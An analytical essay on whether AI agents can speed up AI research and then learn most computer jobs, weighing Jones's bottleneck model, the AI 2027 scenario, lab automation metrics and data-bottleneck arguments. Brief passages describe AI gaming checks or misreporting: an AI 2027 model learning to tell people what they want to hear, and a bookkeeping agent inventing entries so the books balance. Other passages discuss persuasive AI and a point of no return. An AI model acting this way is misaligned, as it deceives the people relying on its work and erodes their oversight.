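R = ((r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n)^(1/θ)

This has the same form as Demirer and colleagues' model of software production, in which θ was −3. The more negative θ is, the more the weakest tasks limit the result. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1. If there are two tasks, both at 1, and a machine makes the output of one almost infinite, R rises only to 2. Jones reports estimates of θ from hundreds of scientific and technical fields. All were negative, and the median was about −1.

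Jones also considers a laboratory that can move the money and people freed by automation to the remaining tasks. If machines do a share f of the tasks perfectly and at no cost, and the laboratory spreads its whole staff over the rest, the speed-up at θ = −1 becomes 1/(1 − f)². Automating half of the tasks then makes research four times faster instead of twice as fast, because half as many tasks remain and each gets twice as many people. AI labs can get only part of this benefit. Engineers who no longer write code can design experiments or review results, but they can't supply computing power, and a company that buys computing capacity more than a year ahead can't quickly turn saved salaries into more of it.

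In Jones's main example, a third of research spending initially goes on machines. If those machines became infinitely productive at everything they already did, research would be 2.25 times faster. If AI accounted for only half of the machines' tasks, and microscopes and other equipment for the rest, research would be 1.44 times faster. Much larger gains require AI to take over people's tasks as well. With infinitely productive AI, research could be at most 4 times faster if AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times faster if it took over 90 per cent.

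Jones thinks superintelligence might multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly the whole job, and much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take a large share. AI research resembles the first group in that its staff work entirely on computers, and the second in that most of their evidence comes from training runs that occupy expensive chips for days. Making one step much faster may not speed up a whole field by much. Jones, an economist, has a computer that does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

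### The sum in *AI 2027*

In the scenario *AI 2027*, agents make algorithmic progress ten times faster by June 2027, but AI progress as a whole becomes only about five times faster. The agents speed up only the algorithms, which used to supply about half of progress, while computing power keeps growing at its usual rate.

To see how the sum works, suppose that in a normal year algorithms become three times as efficient and computing power triples. A developer can then train a model as if it had nine times as many chips, or 3². With a progress multiplier of 10, algorithms make ten years of progress in one, a factor of 3¹⁰, while computing power still triples. The total is 3¹¹. The exponent has risen from 2 to 11, so progress is 5.5 times faster, which *AI 2027* rounds down. For any multiplier m,

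overall speed-up = ½m + ½

The table applies this to other points in the story. The multipliers come from the scenario, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Date in the story | Agents at work | Progress multiplier | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, as 200,000 copies | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, as 250,000 copies | 10 | 5.5 |
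| September 2027 | Agent-4, as 300,000 copies | 50 | 25.5 |

Chips and algorithms are two routes to a better model, and a lab can advance along one without waiting for the other. Speeding up half the work tenfold therefore gives a larger overall speed-up than the 1.8 times that Amdahl's law would predict. Within a research project, however, every step has to happen, so the slowest ones set the pace.

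*AI 2027* includes the steps that agents can't speed up in its estimates of how much faster research goes. In March 2027 of its scenario, Agent-3 gives OpenBrain the labour of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithms advance only four times faster. If coding takes almost no time and progress is still only four times faster, then by Amdahl's law coding was about three quarters of the work. To reach a multiplier of 10 in June, the work that agents can't speed up has to shrink to a tenth of the original project, and to reach 50 in September it has to shrink to a fiftieth. In June, research would still slow by half without people. By September, OpenBrain is short mainly of computing power for experiments. Whether a real lab could get from 4 to 50 in six months depends on how few experiments a very capable agent needs.

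### Researchers on the chip limit

In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought put a version of this question to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and it reported the interviews in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked them to imagine that their company gained 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times faster than a person, a 900-fold increase in research labour. In this scenario, the company had enough chips to run the copies, and its computing power for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

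Each researcher first recalled an important project of at least a month and estimated how much faster the copies would have finished it. They then estimated how long the copies would need to make progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years. Most said the running time of experiments would be the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Their estimates of overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace, and they stressed that they were very unsure. With s at 900, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 2 if agents take over about half of the work and 20 if they take over about 95 per cent. The researchers disagreed on how much of their work would still depend on chips.

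The researchers disagreed most about whether better thinking could get more out of the same experiments. One said that a bug could include asking the wrong question and learning this only from the results, and expected a large gain if every experiment avoided such mistakes. If half of a lab's experiments are wasted this way, agents that prevented the waste would double the number of useful experiments with the same chips. Another researcher suggested that a few experiments supply most of the value, so agents with good judgement might pick more of those. A sceptic replied that people are already good at choosing experiments, that noisy results limit how good anyone can become, and that past experiments give little guidance about what to try next.

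Agents could partly get round the limit on chips by running smaller experiments, which often take longer to code than to run, but some methods work only at scale. One researcher doubted that training on human feedback, which made later chatbots useful, would have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A lab that tested the idea only on small models might have discarded it. Agents could also do work that needs few chips, such as writing better instructions for existing models or making specialised versions of them. One researcher would have most of the agents write training data for the next model.

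Forethought warns that its sample was small and that its interviewees probably represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They were also imagining agents before any could do a day's work. Their reasons have held up better than their estimates, because larger training runs still take time and OpenAI still describes computing power as a limit that may matter more as other limits disappear.

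### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research work Claude does, which it calls the R&D Automation Index. The company explained in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public can't otherwise see how quickly AI is building its successors. The index uses Epoch AI's scale for rating tasks:

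- 0: AI plays no part.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how the work gets done.
- 2: AI assists, and a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI collaborates, doing large pieces under close direction.
- 4: AI leads, completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.
- 5: AI works alone, with little or no human involvement.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude gave the rating.

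By August Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* both report that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and that it did not work alone in any area Anthropic measured. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1 per cent in March.

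Some of this rise may come from where the line falls between levels 3 and 4. An agent that did most of a task under close direction in spring and did it with lighter supervision in summer would move from "collaborates" to "leads", even if its user saved only a little more time. If many tasks were just below the line in February, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all above it at once. Anthropic's models also rated their own company's use of them, working from written records that may be fuller for tasks that agents did. Engadget reports Anthropic's view that any developer could repeat the exercise on its own data and have a third party validate it. Until someone does, the direction of the index is easier to trust than its exact level.

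The index records who does most of a task, not how much time the agent saves, so the 26 per cent is not the f in Amdahl's law. As a rough illustration, suppose agents make the 26 per cent of work that they lead ten times faster, the 64 per cent in which they collaborate one and a half times faster, and the remaining 10 per cent no faster. The work then takes 0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1, or about 55 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8. If collaboration doubles the speed instead, the speed-up is 2.2. Most of the gain that better agents could still bring is in the 64 per cent, where people are closely involved.

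In its July documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". This is consistent with the August figure, because an agent can lead a quarter of a team's tasks under supervision without being able to do any one member's job.

### How often agents succeed

OpenAI instead measured whether agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. It used an AI classifier to read records of agents' work from January to July 2026, estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It found that success rates generally rose across several task lengths. But in the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed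 at least one human intervention.

An intervention can be a one-line correction or an hour of repair work. If a researcher spends an hour in total on instructions, corrections and checks for a task that would otherwise take them six hours, the agent has still cut the researcher's own time by a factor of six. Most of that saving disappears if the researcher has to read everything closely to know when to step in. OpenAI's figure does not separate these cases, so it shows that long tasks still needed a person's attention, but not how much.

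In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results in September as showing flat success on its real research tasks, while OpenAI interpreted them as a general increase. A flat success rate could mean that agents have stopped improving at research, or that researchers give them harder work as their trust grows. Two tasks that would each take a person five hours can differ greatly in difficulty, so the classifier could account for harder work only if it measured difficulty by more than time. OpenAI has since claimed further gains, reporting in the autumn that agents succeeded on nearly half of research tasks of two to four hours, according to TechRadar.

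A success rate also depends on who judges success. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by asking the original researchers to judge agents' work on two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. The team repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and newer models have come out since. But the results fit OpenAI's description of its own agents, which mostly build and run experiments and do hardly any high-level planning.

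Agents that can do the engineering but have unreliable judgement might still speed up a lab a great deal, because the lab's staff can supply the judgement. In Epoch AI's terms, agents would build and run experiments while people decided what to try and analysed the results. The gain would last until there were more results than people could assess.

### Is progress already faster?

Each of these measures covers only part of the work. For the work as a whole, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration.

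Attributing the speedup to agents is harder than measuring it, because Anthropic's fivefold rise in spending on research computing would have sped up progress even without agents. METR's conclusion is compatible with computing having caused part of the speedup. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and agents caused just over half of the extra 0.9, they alone would have made it about 1.45 times as fast. If they caused all of it, the figure is 1.9. The calculation in *AI 2027* would give a progress multiplier of about 1.9 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

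Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which reaches an overall speed-up of 2 in January 2027. A real speed-up of 1.9 in October 2026 would therefore be about three months early. If agents caused only a little over half of the acceleration, the multiplier is close to the 2 that OpenBrain gets from the latest version of Agent-1 at the turn of the year, and the real company is roughly on schedule.

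Anthropic's assessment was more cautious. According to Mowshowitz, its September documentation for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. On METR's central figure, the part that AI caused is also less than a doubling, so the two assessments are closer than they look. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought, after reading her colleagues' report, that Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration had "already been crossed." The disagreement is partly over how to define that threshold and partly over which models to count. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

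METR had not expected this result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has written extensively on automated research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That makes it less likely that METR found acceleration because it was looking for it. Pachocki of OpenAI also describes AI's growing contribution to its own development as a change in the pace of progress, although OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so.

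### The case for a strong loop

People who expect a strong research feedback loop accept that some steps are slow, but they think sceptics exaggerate how much labour it takes to get past them. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a useful measure, the labour speed-up. A speed-up of five means the AI is as useful to the company as having its employees work five times faster. Research may still speed up by less than that, because the company has the same chips.

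Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies this idea to Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of around 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood calls this estimate far too pessimistic and guesses that a labour speed-up of about 5-fold would be enough. It says the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a figure of about 8-fold.

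The gap between 5 and 40 comes from a much smaller disagreement about research. Doubling overall progress takes a progress multiplier of 3, if computing power grows as usual. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 3 in each of these cases:

- labour is 83 per cent of the work and runs 5 times faster
- labour is 76 per cent of the work and runs 8 times faster
- labour is 68 per cent of the work and runs 40 times faster

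So a difference of 15 percentage points in the estimate of labour's share of research can change the required gain in staff productivity by a factor of eight. If labour made up less than two thirds of the work, no productivity gain would be enough. Surveys of productivity are therefore a weak guide to the pace of research, and staff may also misjudge their own gains. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do the whole job.

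A second reply is that f, the automated share of the work, is rising, as the increase in Anthropic's index suggests. Paleka argues that a lab can train its next model on whatever slows it down, which is how OpenBrain in *AI 2027* goes from automating coding to automating the choice of experiments. Under Amdahl's law, raising f from 80 to 95 per cent raises the maximum speedup from 5 times to 20 times. But the tasks left over may be the hardest to automate. In *AI 2027*, research taste is hard to train because a lab finds out slowly whether a choice was good and has few examples to learn from.

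Even a large speed-up becomes a self-sustaining loop only under certain conditions, which Jones's model can make precise. Let Z be the level of the technology, and let progress depend both on the effort R and on how hard new ideas are to find:

rate of progress = c × Z^φ × R

Here c is a constant. If φ is below 1, steady effort produces slower and slower proportional growth as Z rises, and Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 for computer chips. AI research has an extra effect, since a better AI also raises R. Jones shows that a small improvement of 1 per cent in machines raises R by k per cent, where k is the share of research spending that goes on machines. If the machines improve in step with Z, proportional growth speeds up only when

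k > 1 − φ

If φ is 0.5, for example, sustaining a loop would require more than half of research spending to go on machines that improve as AI does. Chips that run experiments don't qualify, because a better agent doesn't make them compute faster. Agents themselves were probably less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in October 2026. On those numbers, better agents doing the same tasks would not sustain a loop, and k would fall further as they improved, because spending would shift to the parts of research that remained slow. Agents raise k when they take over new tasks, so a strong loop requires them to keep taking over more, including choosing and designing experiments.

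Jones's result applies to a lab that already divides its budget as well as it can. OpenAI's agent use was doubling every month, which suggests that labs were still far from that point in 2026. METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed some of the evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

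## Whether AI can become generally capable without wide use in the economy

If agents speed up a developer's research, the company has ever better AI researchers. But the strong version of the assumption also requires these agents to become good at most jobs done from a computer, such as bookkeeping, contract law, sales and management, before employers have given them much practice. "Good at a job" can mean that an agent does the job well on its first day, or that it can learn the job within weeks, as a capable new employee does. A lab without customers has a better chance of building the second kind of agent than the first.

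### From automated coders to every other job

*AI 2027* covers this step in less than a year. In January 2027 of the story, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on synthetic data and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves working through long tasks. It also trains the model almost continuously on video games, coding problems and research tasks, and updates it every day with data from the previous day's version.

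In March, agents take over the coding, and OpenBrain uses them to build training environments, or practice tasks that are scored automatically. These target Agent-3's weak skills. To teach large-scale cooperation, for example, OpenBrain gives a thousand copies a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and scores them on how impressive their results are.

In iterated distillation and amplification, the model learns from its own best work. OpenBrain gives the model extra time, tools or advice from other copies, keeps the best answers and trains a new model to reach them quickly. Then it repeats this with the new model. The method works only if OpenBrain can identify the best answers. Computers can often do that in mathematics and programming, and *AI 2027* assumes that by early 2027 the models can also judge work that has no single right answer.

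In the scenario, Agent-4 learns much more efficiently than earlier models by September, though it still needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain. Superintelligence follows in December. The scenario gives no comparable figure for data. A developer can buy more chips but may have no way to get more examples of how a particular insurer settles disputed claims.

Automated coders could quickly fix an AI agent's known failures in other jobs, but they wouldn't help a lab notice how the agent would fail in a job it has never done. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure. As a rough calculation, if each of the 1,000 or so occupations in the O\*NET database had 100 such weak points, fixing them all would take 100,000 engineer-weeks,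 or about 2,000 years for one person. Agent-3's copies, which together match about 1.5 million top human coders, would finish in less than a day, provided someone had already observed the failures.

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Paleka also expects developers to automate AI research first and other work abruptly afterwards. He thinks models improved broadly from 2019 to 2023 because developers trained them on ever more internet text, whereas recent gains come from training on carefully chosen data and tasks. He expects public models to do much worse for a year or two at work unrelated to AI research than they could with targeted training, because developers' best staff will be busy elsewhere. This supports the order of events in *AI 2027*, but it also gives a reason for doubt, because if models now improve mainly at what developers deliberately teach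 them, every job needs its own training material.

### Practice, missing data and tests that mislead

Reed makes the fullest case that the material has to come from use in a May 2026 essay. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He expects automated researchers in an isolated lab to raise their scores on the lab's own tests without becoming much better at work outside it.

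His first premise is that AI systems get good at what they practise. He points out that models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are far from able to practise law, and he sees no reason for this unevenness to end when AI research is automated. He argues that if reinforcement learning taught broad skills, AI companies would have shown it by now. The lack of such a demonstration is fairly weak evidence, since companies keep many results private and the method is young.

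Reed's second premise is that developers lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet has plenty of writing about closing deals and managing companies, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Code is the main exception because the text is the work. For other tasks, he says, training a model on the internet is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning wouldn't help if no relevant data existed.

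That last point applies better to some jobs than others. Reed's examples include negotiating with the Houthis and judging which drone design would most help Ukraine. Ordinary office jobs leave ledgers, contracts, emails and recorded calls, though AI developers may not have access to them. Reed is arguing against rapid superintelligence in every field, but agents could do most remote jobs without being superintelligent.

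His third premise is that simulation can't fill the gap, partly because a lab can't check its simulations against reality. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used coding test. If graders make that many mistakes in programming, they will probably make more in management. The same problem appears in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain can train Agent-3 to be honest only about claims it can check, and on other subjects the model learns to say what people want to hear. The scenario treats this as a problem with the model's goals, but assumes that its skills keep improving in fields where results are just as hard to check. Results in mathematics can be checked, which may be one reason unreleased models have done so well there.

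Reed also argues that some data doesn't exist until people react to a product. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new service until someone offers it to them, so even a very intelligent simulator would have to guess. He credits the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek but notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. But human managers lack this information too, which limits how well anyone can plan a product launch. The argument doesn't show that an agent would do worse than a person with the same market research.

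Reed doubts that the lab could instead build an agent that learns on the job as quickly as a person, because researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which way of learning works best. He made essentially the same case in a narration recorded in August. He says that if he is right, policymakers may be paying too much attention to internal deployment, and companies that hold data about real work have more bargaining power than they realise.

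### Learning a job after the research is done

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) accepts that trained models generalise badly but argues that learning methods generalise well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method mastered both games. The Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people now use it to study string theory. Automated researchers would therefore need to find a method that learns from few examples, and could collect the examples later.

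Forethought proposes a way to test such a method inside a lab. Researchers would develop it on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly it learned very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft, using specialised accounting software or navigating a government computer system. They would keep changing the method until it transferred well. This partly answers Reed's point that varied problems are needed, because a lab can collect many digital problems without customers.

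Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero is weak evidence about jobs where results come late or are open to dispute. Human learning is a better comparison, but people who learn physics or accountancy still need years of teaching and supervised practice. A learning method that transfers would shorten an agent's training in a new job, but the agent would still need some.

Forethought agrees that agents would start without the data for most real jobs. It suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would give an agent about 300 years of experience. Doing this for all of the roughly 1,000 occupations in O\*NET, with each person paid at a salary of $100,000 a year, would cost about $33 billion. That is two fifths of what Anthropic raised in its share sale, so money would probably not be the main obstacle.

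Employers might refuse to let AI developers train on their data, however, because that data often sets them apart from competitors. Software companies now win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data. Forethought replies that a developer could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate agent that works only for that firm. It accepts that managers may distrust such promises and that employees may resist training their replacements, but it expects competition to overcome this resistance once one firm in an industry agrees. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the burst of research progress.

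It also concedes that a lack of data may significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are few records of how good researchers choose their experiments. It adds that once agents invent new methods, they won't have millions of human posts and programs to learn them from, as they did for the old ones. Forethought thinks such problems would slow the later research but would be unlikely to double the time it takes.

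Forethought and Reed therefore both expect the missing data to come from workplaces. They disagree about whether a lab can collect enough of it in months by recording people or needs agents to do the work themselves, which takes longer. Forethought's year of learning is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence arrives before agents have had that year.

### What *AI as Normal Technology* claims

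In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Much of their essay is about AI's effects on the economy, which could come slowly even if a lab had an extremely capable agent. But some of their arguments also bear on whether a lab could build such an agent.

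AI may need wide use to close the gap between what it can do and what it does reliably. AlphaZero improved by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how many cars could be on the road at each stage. The comparison probably overstates the delay for office work, where a mistake usually does less harm than a car crash and is easier to undo.

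Tests can also fail to reveal a system's weaknesses before people use it. The software company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting something doctors already knew. Epic had real medical records and still built a flawed tool, which suggests that buying data does not guarantee that an agent will work.

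Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so agents may have to learn complex tasks separately in each one, and that privacy rules limit what firms can share. Unlike Forethought, they also doubt that a single breakthrough will make learning efficient everywhere. They note that language models already learn efficiently from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

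In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they say so little about self-improvement. They think a research feedback loop would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside an AI system. They say a new breakthrough should not make readers doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if abilities keep growing quickly. They also note that developers are moving closer to users. For example, OpenAI's engineers work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan repeated that the slowest step is the last one, when whole industries adapt. In February 2026, he and Kapoor published *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, a paper on measuring the gap between capability and reliability.

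The *AI 2027* team's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, calls the self-improvement loop the two sides' biggest disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, had mostly talked past them. *AI 2027* could turn out to be right about ability and Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy. For example, a lab might have an agent able to keep a bank's books while the bank's managers, auditors and regulators refused to let it.

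### An agent that keeps a firm's accounts

Bookkeeping is a useful test because it is done on a computer, follows written rules and leaves records. Suppose a wholesaler with 2,000 transactions a month wants an agent to record invoices, match them to payments, close the accounts each month and estimate which customers won't pay.

A lab could simulate much of this by inventing thousands of firms, filling their records with known errors and scoring an agent on how many it finds. Double-entry bookkeeping also provides an automatic check, since the debits and credits have to match. But the totals still match when an agent books a repair as new equipment, or invents an entry to hide a difference it can't explain. An agent trained only to balance the books could learn to invent such entries.

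The lab could also buy practice material. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. The lab could similarly buy recordings of accountants at work, which would show the steps between an invoice and the finished accounts, and old ledgers, which would show which customers eventually paid.

| Part of the job | What a lab can simulate or buy | What use would add |
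|---|---|---|
| Recording invoices | Invented firms with known errors | Odd habits of real suppliers |
| Closing the month | Recordings of accountants | The firm's unwritten rules |
| Estimating unpaid bills | Old ledgers with known outcomes | How customers respond to the agent's reminders |
| Spotting fraud | Staged frauds | Frauds designed to fool the agent |

More recordings of human work may not be enough to train agents. Reed's essay credits the writer Herbie Bradley with the idea that jobs change in response to AI, so a developer may need to deploy agents to find out what the new tasks are. For example, once many firms use the same accounting agent, thieves will study its mistakes and invent frauds that no recording of a human accountant would show.

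Use also shows how reliable an agent is. If it makes an error in a share p of transactions, the chance that it gets through a month of n transactions without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With one error per 1,000 transactions, about 14 per cent of the wholesaler's months would be error-free. With one per 10,000, about 82 per cent would be. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct transactions in a row. One wholesaler would need 15 months to process that many, while 100 wholesalers would need less than a week. A simulator could produce 30,000 transactions in an hour, but the result would apply only to real firms that resemble the simulated ones.

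Having more customers doesn't always bring feedback sooner. A tax inspector may find an AI accounting agent's error years after the agent made it, however many firms use the agent. A new human accountant's errors can also take years to be found, so employers have someone senior check the work. An agent trained on simulations and recordings could probably start the same way, as a supervised junior, well before anyone could show that it was reliable enough to work alone.

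### The developer's own offices

A developer has its own accounts, contracts, customers and support requests, so it could give its agents some of this experience without involving another firm. Business Report says that major AI companies increasingly use their own systems to automate a wide range of internal tasks. Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work, and he thinks such data could be a crucial resource for Google. But the detailed figures Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 mostly describe research staff and don't show how well agents perform in a finance department.

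Some of this work provides good feedback. Anthropic is now a listed company, so outside auditors check its accounts. Its lawyers learn whether the other side accepts a contract. Customer support offers far more practice, because a product with hundreds of millions of users generates many complaints. But those complaints come from customers, so a developer that stopped selling its models would lose much of its best material for practice.

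The main weakness of this small test economy is its lack of variety. One company closes its monthly accounts 12 times a year, under one set of rules and for one kind of business. If Anthropic's roughly 12,000 largest customers all used its agents for bookkeeping, they would provide about 144,000 monthly closings a year. An agent would also learn little about a farm's stock or a hospital's insurance claims from an AI company's accounts.

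A developer could widen its test economy by buying or starting businesses in other fields. Reed suggests that labs may take over whole industries one by one, and in a footnote he imagines Anthropic building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. The developer would then control the data and not have to persuade another firm to share it. Reed still counts this as involvement in the real economy, and he expects it to be slow and expensive. Expanding into remote work would be cheaper, since a developer could buy an accountancy firm with a thousand clients for much less than a factory costs. The clients would have to agree to let an agent see their books.

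### Chips, power and capital

Even a developer whose agents could learn every job in private would rely on other companies for its computing power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the data centres of the fictional developer OpenBrain need 6 gigawatts of peak power at the end of 2026, out of 38 gigawatts for AI worldwide, and the cost of ownership of its active computing power is $200 billion. AI uses 2.5 per cent of American power capacity at that point. Even in August 2027, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in the scenario.

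AI developers need these goods, but the companies that make them don't have to adopt AI. TSMC can make chips for a developer, and a utility can sell it electricity, without either using its agents. Adoption affects the supply indirectly, by bringing in money from customers and persuading investors to lend more. A government could also provide inputs by force. In the scenario, the White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent without any new customers.

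Epoch AI's article on broad automation adds that research relies on general infrastructure, tools and other people's labour, and that shortages of these would eventually slow a lab with a fixed stock of chips. Adoption would matter more if the developer wanted chip factories and power plants to grow faster than they do now, because its suppliers might then have to use agents or robots themselves. The agents' skill at office work doesn't depend on suppliers adopting them. A developer could pay for its chips by selling coding agents to a few thousand software companies, and train the same models in bookkeeping with simulations, recordings and its own accounts, before most other firms trusted agents to do their bookkeeping.

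## What people outside the labs can see

If a developer can improve its models using a few thousand customers, its own offices and recordings of other people's work, it doesn't need most of the economy to adopt them first. People outside the company would then have to judge its progress from indirect evidence. Forecasters were already arguing in 2018 about how good that evidence would be, although no lab then had an agent valuable enough to reserve for internal use.

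### Would the economy give warning?

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built a system that could outdo people at everything. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with a usual rate of about 3 per cent, and people outside the labs would easily notice the difference.

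Christiano argued that developers try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage. They trade speed against cost and breadth, and the best available combinations tend to improve gradually. A slightly worse version of any revolutionary system should therefore exist a little earlier and already earn a lot of money. Sceptics pointed to the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans, even though their brains are not so different. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas developers constantly select for usefulness. He expected the earlier systems to give only a few years' warning, and he thought governments could easily waste that time.

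Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a more abrupt change, later went through the essay point by point. According to the opening passage of his exchange with Christiano, they disagree mainly about the years before superintelligence, since both expect a superintelligence to change everything.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cared about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The abilities that bring this about may differ from those that raise output, and each takes its own time to have an effect. An AI that is very good at persuasion could change who holds power without producing many goods. He noted that European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, yet world output did not accelerate much until about 1850. He admitted that the analogy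 was far from perfect and that output might accelerate years before the point of no return. He claimed only that output growth and the point of no return are loosely connected.

Christiano was not persuaded. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, which would let firms put each system to work before a far better one arrived.

A simple model shows how much depends on the speed of growth. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output be 1 and AI output be a. If AI output grows g-fold a year, total output first doubles within a year when

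1 + g × a = 2 × (1 + a), or a = 1 / (g − 2)

If AI output triples every year, world output starts doubling within a single year once AI produces as much as people do. By then, world output has roughly doubled over the preceding four years, so people have had warning. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI has added only an eighth to world output, nearly all of it in the last year. The model ignores the stages of work that agents can't yet do, which would hold measured output down for longer.

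By late 2026 part of Christiano's expectation had come true. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $118 billion, although neither had a system that could replace its own researchers. In 2023 supporters of the slow view had proposed a way to count such revenue as evidence. They expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, and argued that someone who held the fast view should expect it to earn anything between $10 million and $10 trillion, a range of six factors of ten. If each factor of ten is equally likely on the fast view, revenue above $100 billion rules out four of the six and favours the slow view by about three to one.

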